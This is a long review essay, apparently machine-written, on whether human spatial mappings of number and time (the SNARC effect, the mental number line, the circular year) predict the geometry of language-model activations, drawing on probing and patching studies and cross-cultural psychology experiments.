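# Do human spatial mappings of number and time predict how language models organize concepts?

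## What it would mean for human mappings to predict a model's geometry

People use space to think about number and time. They put small numbers on one side and large ones on the other, speak of the past as behind them, and picture the year as a line, a ring or some other shape. Psychologists call these habits spatial mappings, and have collected them since Francis Galton gathered sketches of people's "number forms" in the nineteenth century. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots, learn from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. More recently, researchers have found numbers, years and months arranged inside these models in ways that look rather similar to the human mappings.

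The year is the most striking case. In 2017 the website of Norway's public broadcaster asked readers to imagine the year as a circle and mark December and March on it. Laeng and Hofseth (2019), in *Where Are the Months?*, analysed the 76,922 replies. Of the 39,797 respondents who also filled in a questionnaire, about 70% said they pictured the year as an even circle. That figure is probably too high, since they had all just been looking at a circle. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, gave the names of the months to Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, and found that the numbers it computed for them formed a ring in calendar order when plotted.

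For human mappings to predict a model's geometry, the two must do more than look alike. Someone who knew only the psychology should be able to describe how the model arranges concepts before examining it, and some possible result must count as proving them wrong.

### From words to points

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It looks up each token's vector, a list of numbers, in a table called the embedding matrix. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, which *SliceGPT* (Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues, 2024) describes as alternating attention and feed-forward blocks. An attention block mixes in information from other tokens, and a feed-forward block transforms each token's vector on its own. Each block adds its output to the vector it received. A final matrix, the head, turns the result into a score for every possible next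 token.

An activation is the vector that a model computes for a piece of text at one layer. Gemma 2 2B has 26 layers, and each activation is a list of 2,304 numbers, or a point in a space of 2,304 dimensions. Karkada and colleagues used the prompt "The month of the year is x", with a month in place of x, and kept the activation at the final token. This gives twelve points per layer, one for each month. "Geometry" here means where such points lie relative to one another.

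Word embeddings are an older, simpler kind of representation. An embedding algorithm gives each word one vector, based on which words tend to appear near it, and uses that vector in every sentence. The embedding for "May" blends the month with the verb, so Karkada and colleagues had to leave it out when they worked out the axes for their embedding plots. In Gemma, the rest of the prompt determines which "May" is meant, and its point falls among the other months.

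### Looking for a shape in 2,304 dimensions

The simplest measurement is cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two vectors:

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. Computing it for every pair of months gives a twelve-by-twelve table. If the months lie on a ring centred on zero, similarity falls as the months get further apart and then rises again, so that December resembles January about as much as June resembles July.

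Researchers can plot the points using principal components, which are the directions along which a set of vectors varies most, in order. A plot of the first two keeps as much of the variation as any flat picture can, but researchers can also plot other pairs. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found rings of weekdays and months in the older model GPT-2, but usually in the second and third components, because the first tracked something like overall intensity. Searching through enough pairs will produce some attractive pictures by luck, so a ring in the first two components is better evidence than a ring in later ones.

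A probe is a simple function, often a linear one, that a researcher trains to recover some quantity from a model's activations. *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (2026) describes linear probes that predict the logarithm of a number from activations in Mistral 7B. On a test set of numbers in decimal and scientific notation, the probes accounted for more than 99.8% of the variation. On numbers from scientific papers, where the same figure may be a date, a page or a measurement, they accounted for 51%. A high score shows that the quantity can be recovered from the activations, but doesn't show whether the model uses it.

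Researchers test whether an activation affects a model's output by changing it. Steering means changing an activation, for instance by adding a vector to it. Patching means replacing all or part of an activation with its counterpart from another input. If the output changes to match, the activation contributed to it. Engels and colleagues gave Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" and trained a probe to map each activation to a point on a circle of weekdays. They then moved Monday's point to where another day belonged, set the rest of the activation to its average across prompts, and let the model finish. The model's scores shifted towards the answer that fitted the new day.

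### Spacing, shape and direction

A spatial mapping has a shape, a direction and a spacing, and people can agree on one of these while differing on another. Most respondents in the Norwegian survey agreed on a circle, but 75% had the months running clockwise and 19% counter-clockwise. Spacing also varied. On a clock face, 62% put December and March three hours apart, which matches even spacing, while 25% put them four hours apart. Anyone who claims that human mappings predict a model's geometry therefore has to specify whether they mean shape, direction or spacing.

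Take spacing, with the digits 1 to 9. On a linear scale the step from 1 to 2 is the same size as the step from 8 to 9. On a logarithmic scale equal ratios are equally far apart, and the steps look quite different:

$$\ln 2 - \ln 1 \approx 0.69 \qquad\qquad \ln 9 - \ln 8 \approx 0.12$$

On a logarithmic scale of any base, the gap from 1 to 2 is nearly six times the gap from 8 to 9, and the same as the gap from 4 to 8. The human evidence favours this kind of compression. *The Representational Geometry of Number* (2026) recounts that people pick the larger of 1 and 2 faster than the larger of 8 and 9, and that psychologists commonly infer that 8 and 9 sit closer together on a "mental number line". If a model's geometry is similar, its representations of numbers should get closer together as the numbers get bigger. *Number Representations in LLMs* (2025) tests this by projecting activations onto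 a single best-fitting line and measuring the gaps.

The spacing prediction fails if the gaps between numbers are even, widen, or depend on something other than the numbers' size. They could depend on how the numbers are written, because a model receives numbers as digits. Gemma 2 2B splits years into single digits, and Karkada and colleagues found that prompts for 1735, 1835 and 1935 produced similar activations even though these years are each a century apart. *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (2026) found that the logarithm of a number's size explained 55–63% of the variation in distances between activations, while the number of digits explained 8–15%. The prediction would have failed if these figures had been reversed.

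Between 1 and 9, a number and its logarithm correlate at about 0.95, so a probe for either will do fairly well on the other. A logarithmic fit is evidence of logarithmic spacing only if it clearly beats a linear fit on the same data.

For historical time, the compressed scale should use the logarithm of each year's distance from a reference year, so that the step from 5 to 10 years away is as wide as the step from 100 to 200. The logarithm of the year number itself is no use, since 2020 is only half a percent larger than 2010. *The Other Mind* (2025) reports that a scale based on distance from a reference year best matched how most of its twelve models rated the similarity of pairs of years. However, these ratings are model output, which can be compressed even when activations are not.

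Shape is easier to check, because the first and last items are neighbours on a ring but farthest apart on a straight line. If twelve months are spaced evenly on a circle of radius 1, each is 0.52 from its neighbours, including December and January. On a straight line with the same spacing, December is 5.7 from January. An open line can curve so far that it looks nearly like a ring in a two-dimensional plot, so the test should measure the distance between the two ends. A December far from January would refute the prediction that a model arranges the months in a circle as people do, and so would a closed ring with the months out of order.

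However, a ring of months in the right order is weaker support than it looks, because anyone who knew that January follows December would have guessed a circle without reading any psychology. The human mapping is useful as a predictor only where it goes beyond what the calendar implies or differs from it. In this respect, compressed spacing, with 8 and 9 closer together than 1 and 2, is a better test, and direction, with 1 on the left, should be better still, since arithmetic implies neither.

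### Why direction is the hard case

People in Western cultures respond faster to small numbers with the left hand and to large numbers with the right, which psychologists call the SNARC effect. *Spatial Presentations, but Not Response Formats Influence Spatial-Numerical Associations in Adults* gives the example of comparing digits with 5, where people respond faster to 2 with the left hand and to 8 with the right. In a plot of a model's principal components, the side on which 1 falls is arbitrary, because a component has no preferred sign and flipping it swaps left and right. Finding 1 on the left is therefore not evidence of a similar effect in the model.

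The problem affects a model's internal space as well as plots of it. Ashkboos and colleagues prove that one can rotate the whole space without changing the model's outputs. Multiplying the embedding matrix by a rotation $Q$, where $QQ^\top = I$, makes every vector $x$ start out as $xQ$. Multiplying the matrices that read from this space by $Q^\top$ cancels the rotation before each block's computation, and multiplying the matrices that write to it by $Q$ restores the rotation afterwards. The head is also multiplied by $Q^\top$, which leaves the next-token scores unchanged. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) reports a test of this on a real model with a random rotation. The model's prediction error changed only slightly, by much less than it varies between training runs that differ only in their random starting point.

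Spacing and shape survive this treatment, because a rotation leaves every inner product alone:

$$(xQ)\cdot(yQ) = xQQ^\top y^\top = x \cdot y$$

Rotation therefore preserves distances and cosine similarities. *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* (2021) borrows a definition of shape as whatever remains after rotations are removed. Rotation doesn't preserve direction, even whether a ring runs clockwise, because a ring in three or more dimensions can be turned over so that the months run the other way. So the finding that 75% of Norwegians picture the year as clockwise predicts nothing about the ring of months in Gemma.

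The proof covers models that use RMSNorm, one common way of rescaling vectors between blocks. The alternative, LayerNorm, also subtracts the average of the coordinates, and *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this singles out one direction. Ashkboos and colleagues address this by folding the subtraction into the neighbouring matrices. Training also leaves some coordinates with unusually large values, an effect that Elhage and colleagues tentatively attribute to Adam, the standard training algorithm. Neither effect gives a reason to call one direction left and another right.

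So the prediction needs to be restated as a link between numerical size and the words or concepts "left" and "right". One could compute the cosine between the vector from a model's activation for 1 to its activation for 9 and the vector from "left" to "right". Rotating the activation space does not change this cosine. The human mapping predicts that it is positive. The prediction fails if the cosine is near zero or no larger than for unrelated pairs of words, and it fails more badly if the cosine is negative.

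Human-like mappings can also be tested in a model's behaviour. In *Cognitive Effects in Large Language Models*, Shaki, Kraus and Wooldridge (2023) told GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, to answer "left" or "right" depending on whether a number word was smaller or larger than 5. It gave the correct answer an average probability of 0.91 when small went with "left", as in the human pattern, and 0.74 when the instruction was reversed. When the task was to sort odd from even, the average was lower for the human-like pairing (0.68) than for the opposite one (0.82). Adding a question about whether the number was greater than five brought the human-like pattern back. Shaki and colleagues conclude that the effect appears only when size matters to the task. This limits the parallel with people, who show the effect in odd-or-even tasks, the typical human experiment, without any reminder about size. "Right"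 can also mean correct, so the model might be linking numbers to the two words through good and bad rather than through space, an explanation that some psychologists offer for people too.

### Three explanations of the resemblance

The shared-structure view is that number and time have an order of their own that any good learner will pick up, even from pictures. The image-recognition networks in *Computer Vision Modeling of the Development of Geometric and Numerical Concepts in Humans* (2025) seem to do so. The word-statistics view is that patterns in which words appear near each other are enough to produce the shapes in models. Hutchinson and Louwerse (2014), in *Language statistics explain the spatial-numerical association of response codes*, argue that such patterns also help explain the human association between number and space. The body-and-culture view is that human mappings come from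 hands, reading, clocks and calendars, and that a model trained on text can pick up only the traces of these that people have left in their writing.

All three accounts are compatible with a ring of months, but they differ on direction. Shared structure alone gives no reason to expect a model to associate "small" with "left", because nothing about quantity favours the left. Word statistics give a reason to the extent that the training text pairs the two words. If body and culture are what matter, the association should follow the reading habits of the people who wrote the text, and should be weaker in the model than in those people.

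## How people link numbers to space

Psychologists infer how people arrange numbers mostly from reaction times. Adults almost never get "Which is larger, 4 or 7?" wrong, but they take longer to compare some pairs of digits than others. This pattern of delays is the main evidence for the hypothesis that people represent numbers as ordered positions on a mental number line.

Moyer and Landauer (1967), in *Time required for Judgements of Numerical Inequality*, timed adults as they picked the larger of two digits. People answered faster the further apart the digits were, which psychologists call the distance effect. Of the explanations they considered, this best fits the idea that people compare digits much as they compare the lengths of two sticks, where a big difference is easy to see. If people had memorised the answer for every pair, 2 and 9 should take about as long as 2 and 3, and if they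 counted across the gap, wider gaps should take longer.

People compare two small numbers faster than two large ones when the gap is the same, so they answer faster for 1 and 2 than for 8 and 9. Experimenters have found this size effect with Arabic digits, written number words and patterns of dots. Together, the two effects mean that difficulty depends roughly on the ratio between the numbers.

### Compressed spacing or growing noise?

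A standard model of these effects assumes that each number $n$ produces a noisy value in the mind, with mean $q(n)$ and standard deviation $w(n)$. To compare $a$ with a larger number $b$, a person checks which value came out higher. The chance of a correct answer is

$$P(\text{correct}) = \Phi\left(\frac{q(b)-q(a)}{\sqrt{w(a)^2+w(b)^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$, the cumulative normal curve, rises from 0.5 towards 1 as the fraction grows. There are two simple ways to make the fraction depend only on the ratio of $b$ to $a$. The line can be logarithmic with the same noise everywhere, or evenly spaced with noise that grows in proportion to the number:

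$$\frac{\ln(b/a)}{\sqrt{2}\,w} \qquad\text{or}\qquad \frac{b-a}{w\sqrt{a^2+b^2}}$$

Both expressions come to about 0.083/w for 8 and 9, and to 0.49/w and 0.45/w for 1 and 2, so they are hard to distinguish from behaviour. Recordings from the prefrontal cortex of monkeys looking at dots favour the compressed version, but this result may not apply to people who learned digits at school.

The ambiguity matters when the comparison is with a language model, because a model given the same prompt computes essentially the same activation every time and so has no obvious counterpart to noise that grows with the number. The spacing of the points is easier to check, and it differs between the two versions. Evenly spaced numbers in a model would be inconsistent with the logarithmic version but not with the human reaction times.

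### Odd or even

Distance and size effects don't show whether people link numbers to left or right. The classic evidence for such a link comes from nine experiments published by Dehaene, Bossini and Giraux in 1993. People pressed a left or right key to report whether a number was odd or even. They responded faster to small numbers with the left key and to large numbers with the right key, which the researchers named the SNARC effect. The side of space seemed to matter more than the hand, because when people crossed their hands, the right hand, now on the left, was quicker for small numbers.

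Parity is a useful task because a number's size doesn't affect whether it is odd or even. When people judge whether a digit is above or below 5, the instructions pair small numbers with one of the keys. In a parity task, each key covers both small and large numbers, and people swap keys halfway through, so they respond to every digit on both sides. If they are still faster to respond to small numbers on the left, they must be processing size even though the task doesn't require it.

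To measure the effect, researchers take the average right-hand time for each digit, subtract the left-hand time, and fit a line:

$$\text{RT}_{\text{right}}(n) - \text{RT}_{\text{left}}(n) = c + s\,n$$

A negative slope $s$ means that the right hand gets faster relative to the left as the numbers grow. In *One direction?*, Bulut, Roth and colleagues (2024) ran the task online with 130 participants in Germany, showing each digit 40 times. The average slope was −6.0 milliseconds per unit, so the right hand gained about 48 milliseconds relative to the left between 1 and 9. The effect is large relative to the variation between people, at about 0.9 standard deviations.

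The mental number line in textbooks describes a group average, and many individuals don't show a clear SNARC effect. Bulut and colleagues also estimated the slopes each participant's data would produce by chance, and set a cut-off that about 5% of people would pass if nobody had the effect. Of the German participants, 57% passed, 5% had a reliably reversed effect, and the rest showed no clear effect.

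*On the cognitive link between space and number* (2008), a meta-analysis by Wood and colleagues, pooled 106 experiments from 46 studies, with 2,206 participants. The effect was stronger when the task, the stimuli or the participants' characteristics led to deeper processing of numerical size. The average experiment had only about 21 participants, enough to detect a large effect but too few to compare groups reliably.

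### A stored line, a remembered list or a pair of labels

People respond to 5 faster with the left hand when the numbers run from 4 to 9, and faster with the right when they run from 0 to 5. This is evidence against the account of Dehaene and colleagues, who took the SNARC effect to show that people hold a left-to-right number line in long-term memory. On that account, a number's place in space is part of what people know about it, so 5 should have the same place in both ranges. A defender can reply that people zoom in on the relevant stretch of the line, but then much of the effect depends on the task.

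The main rival account places the spatial link in working memory, the limited store that people use for whatever they are currently doing. In a 2011 experiment, van Dijck and Fias had people memorize the order of a sequence of fruit and vegetable names. The participants then sorted the names into fruit and vegetables by pressing a left or right key. They responded faster with the left hand to names from early in the sequence and with the right hand to later ones. People have no lifelong link between particular fruits or vegetables and the left or right, so the link must have come from the order they had just learned.

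Abrahamse, van Dijck and Fias (2016), in *How Does Working Memory Enable Number-Induced Spatial Biases?*, develop this into a general account. People hold the numbers from a task in working memory and arrange them on a spatial template, which years of reading and schooling have taught them to fill from left to right. Each number then counts as left or right depending on its position relative to the middle of the set. The account predicts that 5 will switch sides when the set changes. It also predicts that filling working memory with something else will abolish the SNARC effect, as several experiments have found. The result also depends on the type of load. When Lindemann and colleagues had people remember three digits while judging parity, the effect persisted with 3-4-5 and 5-3-4 but disappeared with 5-4-3, presumably because a descending list interferes with the usual ascending one.

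Two further experiments complicate the working-memory account. Ginsburg and Gevers, and later Huber and colleagues, had people memorise a list of numbers and found that a number's place in the list and its ordinary size had additive effects on the response. They concluded that people have a stored link between number and space as well as a temporary one. Abrahamse and colleagues reply that the memorised list and the familiar sequence from 1 to 9 can be active in working memory together. This reply fits the results, but it makes the account hard to distinguish from a mental number line, because it assumes a permanently stored sequence that people lay out from left to right whenever they see a digit.

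Both sides seem to need order. *Ace in the hole* (2026) cites experiments by Gevers and colleagues with letters, which have an order but no size. People responded faster with the left hand to letters from the start of the alphabet and with the right hand to letters from the end. Dehaene and colleagues had earlier found the effect weak or absent with letters, so letters may be a less reliable case than digits. Months and weekdays also produce the effect.

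Proctor and Cho argued in 2006 that people doing a two-choice task code one member of each pair as positive and the other as negative. "Large" and "right" are positive, "small" and "left" are negative, and responses are faster when the signs match. On this account, people don't need a mental line or list of numbers, and similar effects should appear even when the responses have no left or right. Landy, Jones and Hummel found such an effect in a parity task with spoken answers, where large numbers sped up "yes" and small numbers sped up "no".

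This account also predicts faster responses to even numbers on the right and odd numbers on the left, because "even" is usually the positive member of its pair. Earlier work found this pattern, but Bulut and colleagues found no average effect among their German, Turkish or Iranian participants. The account does not obviously explain why the SNARC effect would vary with script direction. Matching signs may still contribute to the effect when a task has only two answers. Hutchinson and Louwerse offer an alternative to all three explanations, based on word patterns.

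### Does seeing a number move attention?

For years, the best argument for a stored number line was a 2003 experiment by Fischer, Castel, Dodd and Pratt. They showed people a 1, 2, 8 or 9 in the middle of a screen, followed by a white circle on the left or right. People pressed a key as soon as they saw the circle. The digit didn't predict where the circle would appear, and there was only one key, so people couldn't favour a left or right response. Even so, they spotted circles on the left faster after small digits and circles on the right faster after large ones. If just looking at a number shifts attention to the left or right, space seems to be part of the number's meaning.

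The original experiment had ten participants. Colling, Szűcs and colleagues (2020), in *Registered Replication Report on Fischer, Castel, Dodd, and Pratt (2003)*, repeated it with 1,105 people in 17 laboratories, after publicly registering their method and analysis. The table shows how many milliseconds faster people responded when digit and side matched.

| Delay between digit and circle | Original, 10 people | Replication, 1,105 people |
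|---|---:|---:|
| 250 ms | −5.00 | −0.05 |
| 500 ms | 18.00 | 1.06 |
| 750 ms | 23.00 | 0.19 |
| 1,000 ms | 11.00 | 0.18 |

Across all participants and delays, the difference was in the predicted direction exactly half the time. At 500 milliseconds it was statistically distinguishable from zero, but Colling and colleagues think an effect of about one millisecond is too small for any plausible mechanism. Finger-counting habits, handedness and arithmetic skill made no real difference to the results either.

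This removes one piece of evidence for the stored line but doesn't refute it. Some versions of the task that force people to think about the digit do produce an effect. Patients who neglect the left side of space after damage to the right side of the brain also provide evidence. They place the middle of a physical line too far to the right, and when asked for the number halfway between 1 and 9, they tend to say 7. But the ordinary SNARC effect, though robust, can't by itself show whether the line is stored, because it always involves choosing between two responses.

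### Readers of Arabic, Hebrew and Farsi

If the direction comes from reading, people who read from right to left should show a weaker or reversed effect. Dehaene and colleagues found no overall SNARC effect among Iranians living in France, although it was stronger in those who had lived there longer. *Reading habits for both words and numbers contribute to the SNARC effect* (Shaki, Fischer and Petrusic, 2009) tested the idea more systematically by comparing three groups of adults. The Canadians read both words and numbers rightward, the Palestinians read both leftward, and the Israelis read Hebrew text leftward but numbers rightward. The results fit the prediction closely, with slopes of −10.8 milliseconds per unit for the Canadians, +12.6 for the Palestinians and +1.3 for the Israelis.

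Later work casts doubt on the full reversal. Bulut and colleagues note that these early studies tested between 11 and 20 people per group and could reliably detect only fairly large effects. In *It Does Exist!*, Zohar-Shai, Tzelgov and colleagues report an ordinary left-to-right effect in native Hebrew speakers. *A FIRST* reports the same effect in Egyptians who read both Arabic and English. In *Does the Brain Care Which Direction We Read?*, Bahreini, Artemenko and colleagues (2025) report that the full reversal did not replicate.

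Bulut and colleagues compared people in Germany, Iran and Turkey. They chose Turkey because it switched from a right-to-left script to the Latin alphabet in 1928, and they suspected that some older habits of arranging things had survived the change. The slopes in the parity task were in the order they predicted.

| | Germany | Turkey | Iran |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Participants | 130 | 112 | 75 |
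| Average slope (ms per unit) | −6.0 | −3.4 | −1.7 |
| Reliable SNARC effect | 57% | 38% | 29% |
| Reliably reversed effect | 5% | 12% | 12% |

The Iranian average was so close to zero that a Bayesian test was inconclusive about whether there was an effect. The Turkish and German participants both read from left to right, so reading direction can't fully explain the difference between them. Bulut and colleagues suggest other cultural habits, such as which way people order pictures or draw lines. The three countries ranked in the same order on a questionnaire about such habits as they did on the slopes, but within each country a person's answers did not predict that person's slope. The samples also differed in other ways; for example, men made up 80% of the Iranians and 28% of the Germans. The ranking of countries is therefore decent evidence that culture matters, but much weaker evidence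 about which part of culture is responsible.

Experiments that change what people read are a more direct test. In *Reading space into numbers* (2008), people who read both Russian and Hebrew had a smaller SNARC effect after reading Hebrew than after reading Russian. Listening to the two languages made no such difference. However, Pitt and Casasanto had English speakers read mirror-reversed English and found no change in the effect. They argue that an experience shapes a mapping between two things only if it pairs them. Reading pairs space with time, since later words are further along the line, but it pairs space with number only when numbers appear on the page in some spatial order. In *How to cook a SNARC*, Fischer, Mills and Shaki placed numbers in a spatial order, near the left or right ends of lines of text, and the effect changed during reading.

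Speed should then follow reading direction more closely than number does, because reading involves movement in one direction. In *Culture shapes the SNARC-like effect for visual speed*, Dalmaso, Jansarvatan and colleagues (2026) asked 30 Iranian students in Italy whether moving dots were faster or slower than a reference speed. The students responded to slow dots faster with the right key than with the left (754 against 774 milliseconds), while for fast dots response times did not differ between the keys. Italians in an earlier experiment had shown the opposite mapping. The Iranians also answered faster the further the speed was from the reference, and this distance effect was about as strong as the Italians'.

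### Adults with little schooling, children and chicks

The Tsimane' are farmers and foragers in the Bolivian Amazon, many of whom read little. In *Spatial concepts of number, size, and time in an indigenous culture*, Pitt, Ferrigno and colleagues (2021) gave 96 Tsimane' a board with a three-dot block in the middle and had them place blocks with one, two, four and five dots. They put the blocks in perfect order far more often than expected by chance, but were as likely to run them from right to left as from left to right. American children aged three to five did the same, while all 18 American adults ran the numbers from left to right. Only the most educated Tsimane' showed any sign of preferring left to right.

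A second experiment asked 60 Tsimane' to arrange number, size and time along three axes: left to right, up and down, and towards and away from themselves. If the mind has a single line for all magnitudes, as some theories hold, a person whose numbers increase leftward should also arrange sizes and times to increase leftward. When people's arrangements had a clear direction, all three matched in 42% of cases. Chance would give 25%, and a single shared line should give close to 100%. Number and size matched most often, in 80% of cases, perhaps because more things usually take up more room. Number and time matched in 53% of cases, barely above the 50% expected by chance.

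A slight bias could show up in a SNARC experiment, which measures differences of a few hundredths of a second, but not in the slow, deliberate task of arranging blocks. Still, these results are hard to reconcile with a strong inborn preference for the left.

Even showing differences between numbers as distances along a line may depend on schooling. Núñez, Cooperrider and Wassmann (2012), in *Number Concepts without Number Lines in an Indigenous Group*, tested unschooled Yupno adults in Papua New Guinea. These adults had exact concepts of number and assigned numbers to places, but did not use distance along a line to show how far apart numbers were. The study tested how people lay numbers out when asked to, and someone who doesn't use distance this way could still find 8 and 9 harder to compare than 1 and 2.

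The evidence that the link between numbers and space is biological comes from subjects who can't have learned to read. After newborns up to three days old got used to one number of dots, they looked left when shown fewer and right when shown more. Bahreini and colleagues also describe experiments by Rugani and colleagues, who trained three-day-old chicks to walk around a panel showing a fixed number of items. The chicks then tended to go to the left of two panels when both showed a smaller number than in training, and to the right one when both showed a larger number. Rhesus monkeys did better with targets on the left when there were two dots, and with targets on the right when there were six or more.

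Researchers disagree about what these findings mean. The two halves of the brain process coarse and fine visual patterns differently, and a display with many dots has more fine detail than one with few. A chick or a newborn might therefore turn left or right without linking number to space. In another study, chicks' experiences before the test changed which direction they preferred.

Older infants may have learned to link numbers to space. Nuerk, Patro and colleagues (2015) note in *How space-number associations may be created in preliterate children* that seven-month-olds in Italy who showed a preference had already had seven months to pick up regularities from adults. They also point out that most British preschoolers count objects from left to right and most Palestinian ones from right to left, before either group can read. Watching adults read picture books and count objects might explain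 this difference, which neither an inborn bias nor the children's own reading can. In a short training task by Patro and colleagues, three- and four-year-olds moved a frog across a pond on a touch screen, and the direction they moved it determined which side they then linked with small numbers. If humans are born with a leftward bias for small numbers, short training can override it, at least for a while.

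### What to expect of a model

The human evidence supports a firm prediction that a system that represents numbers as people do should keep them in order and make 8 and 9 harder to tell apart than 1 and 2, because the ratio between them is smaller. Logarithmic spacing is the simplest geometry that would do this, and it is specific enough to be tested and disproved.

The predicted direction of the link depends on the model's training text. A model trained mostly on text by left-to-right readers might link small numbers with "left", though only modestly, and one trained mostly on Farsi should do so less. The link should also depend on context, as it does in people, who tend to link 5 with left when the numbers run from 4 to 9 and with right when they run from 0 to 5. A model that linked 5 with the same side in both ranges would be unlike people, even if it always linked 1 with left.

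## How people lay out time, in lines and in circles

English speakers describe the future as ahead of them and the past as behind them, but they usually arrange pictures of a sequence of events from left to right. Psychologists use the term "mental time line" for the tendency to place earlier and later events at different positions in space. Time is a harder case than number because many units of time repeat. People picture the months both as a row from January to December and as a loop.

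### Keys, lines and mouse movements

Researchers usually measure the mental time line much as they measure the SNARC effect. People read a word such as "yesterday" or "tomorrow" and press a left or right key to report whether it refers to the past or the future. Readers of left-to-right scripts respond faster when the past goes with the left key. Vallesi, Binns and Shallice (2008) found a similar effect for durations. People who saw a cross for a shorter or longer time responded faster when they used the left hand for short durations and the right for long ones.

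The effect depends heavily on the task. *Keeping track of time* (Malyshevskaya, Miklashevsky and colleagues, 2023) reports that a meta-analysis by von Sobbe and colleagues found an average effect of 0.46 standard deviations, but that most of the strong results come from tasks in which people have to sort things by time. When time is irrelevant to the task, for example when people only decide whether a sentence makes sense, the effect is often weak or absent. People seem to map number to space more automatically, since the SNARC effect appears even when they are judging whether a number is odd or even.

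In key-press tasks, people might pair "past" with "left" because the two labels go together, without picturing time as a line. Line bisection avoids this problem by having people mark the middle of a horizontal line. If a word draws attention to the left, the mark should shift left too. Mouse tracking records the hand's path to the mark, so it may detect a pull to one side that people correct before they click.

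Malyshevskaya and colleagues combined the two methods. Their 57 Russian-speaking participants heard an hour, a weekday or a month, then moved a mouse from the bottom of the screen to the middle of a line near the top. Half the words came from early in the day, week or year (5 a.m., Monday, February) and half from late (8 p.m., Saturday, October). The table shows how many pixels further right people went after late words than after early ones, on lines 650 to 850 pixels long. If people lay out time from left to right, these numbers should be positive.

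| | First crossing of the line | Final click |
|---|---:|---:|
| Hours | −0.5 | +0.7 |
| Weekdays | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| Months | +2.3 | 0.0 |

Only the two positive figures differ significantly from zero, and neither would remain significant after a standard correction for six comparisons. The mouse paths are not much clearer. Across all the words, they drifted in the expected direction during the first 60 milliseconds, but about 400 milliseconds into the movement, the paths for hours differed in the opposite direction. Malyshevskaya and colleagues suggest that people were overcorrecting. They describe their findings as "unequivocal support" for a general horizontal time line, a much stronger claim than these results justify.

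Key-press experiments give better evidence that people lay out months in a line. In 2003 Gevers, Reynvoet and Fias found that Dutch speakers responded faster with the left hand to months early in the year and with the right hand to later ones. They found the same pattern for weekdays a year later. But some other researchers have failed to find a stable effect for months.

People can also acquire a left-to-right order within seconds and lose it as easily. In *Mechanism of the SNARC Effect*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2018) had students memorise five digits that appeared one after another in the middle of a screen, such as 8-9-5-1-2, and then report whether a given digit had come before or after the 5. With the right hand, they responded faster to digits that had come after the 5 than to those before it (624 against 653 milliseconds). When the digits appeared at successive positions across the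 screen, half the time from right to left, the effect of temporal order disappeared and screen position affected responses instead.

### Other places for the past

The direction of the time line follows the direction of reading fairly closely. Hebrew speakers, who read from right to left, commonly place earlier events on the right. In 2014 Casasanto and Bottini reported that reading mirror-reversed text could reverse the time line, although it leaves the SNARC effect unchanged.

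Some speakers of Aymara, a language of the Andes, put the past in front of them and the future behind. The word *nayra* means "eye" or "front" and also refers to the past, while *qhipa* means "back" and also refers to the future. Núñez and Sweetser reported in 2006 that older speakers who knew little Spanish gestured forward when talking about the past. Younger speakers who were fluent in Spanish tended to gesture the other way. One common explanation for putting the past in front is that people have seen it but can't see the future.

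Mandarin speakers can also describe time vertically, since the Mandarin for "last month" contains the word for "up" and "next month" contains the word for "down". Psychologists have argued for years over whether this wording affects how people think. Boroditsky reported in 2001 that it did, but other researchers could not reproduce the result. In 2011, Boroditsky, Fuhrman and McCormick used a different task, with response keys one above the other, and found that Mandarin speakers were more likely than English speakers to link "earlier" with the upper key. Some experiments with Europeans have found the opposite, with the past low and the future high.

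The Yupno of Papua New Guinea point downhill for the past and uphill for the future, whichever way they are facing. They have this spatial layout for time even though they did not use distance along a line to show differences between numbers.

Even within one language, the direction people give time in speech can differ from the direction they show in key presses. English has many phrases that put the future ahead and hardly any that put it on the right, yet English speakers link the future with the right when they press keys. Anyone predicting direction in a model from human behaviour therefore has to choose a language and decide whether to use its phrases or its speakers' reaction times.

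### A year in the shape of a circle

The Norwegian survey is the largest study of circular time, but it steered people towards a circle in two ways. It showed them a circle first, and Laeng and Hofseth's question about shape offered "an even circle" as an answer, while anyone who imagined something else had to choose "other" and type a description.

Even so, about 12% described an ellipse or a spiral, 8% a line and 1% a square. Another 10% gave other answers, such as months arranged around the garden of a childhood home. On average, people who chose the line rated the naturalness of a circular year at 2.5 out of 5, while those who chose the circle rated it at 4.5. Respondents who had seen a circular year planner at work or school were somewhat more likely to choose the circle. Handedness, age and region made almost no difference.

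Laeng and Hofseth inferred the 75% clockwise and 19% counter-clockwise figures from the clock positions people gave for December and March, as the survey did not ask which way the months ran. December at 12 and March at 3, for example, counts as clockwise. This assumes that December to March takes up less than half the circle. The positions might also reflect a habit of numbering the months rather than a picture of the year, since March is month 3 and December is month 12. Numbering can't explain all the answers, though, because about a quarter as many people put December near 6 o'clock as near 12, and a similar proportion put March near 9 rather than 3.

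Leone and colleagues had earlier asked people to arrange the four seasons on a blank screen, so as not to suggest a shape. On average, people placed the seasons in a rough circle, which supports the Norwegian result, but the circle ran counter-clockwise. They placed weekdays in a line that rose slightly from left to right, even though weekdays repeat as regularly as seasons. The ring of weekdays that Engels and colleagues found in GPT-2 is therefore closer to the repeating cycle of the week than to the line these people made.

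For some people, the layout is part of everyday experience. *An extended case study on the phenomenology of sequence-space synesthesia* (Gould, Froese and colleagues, 2014) describes a condition in which numbers, letters or months seem to occupy precise places in space. Estimates of its prevalence run as high as 20%. Laeng and Hofseth cite a study of 571 self-reported cases in which the most common shape for time was a line, at 27%. Fewer than 20% arranged the months in a circle, so a circle is not especially typical of people with the condition. The man Gould and colleagues interviewed had one layout for years, another for months and several more for time.

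### Rulers and clock faces

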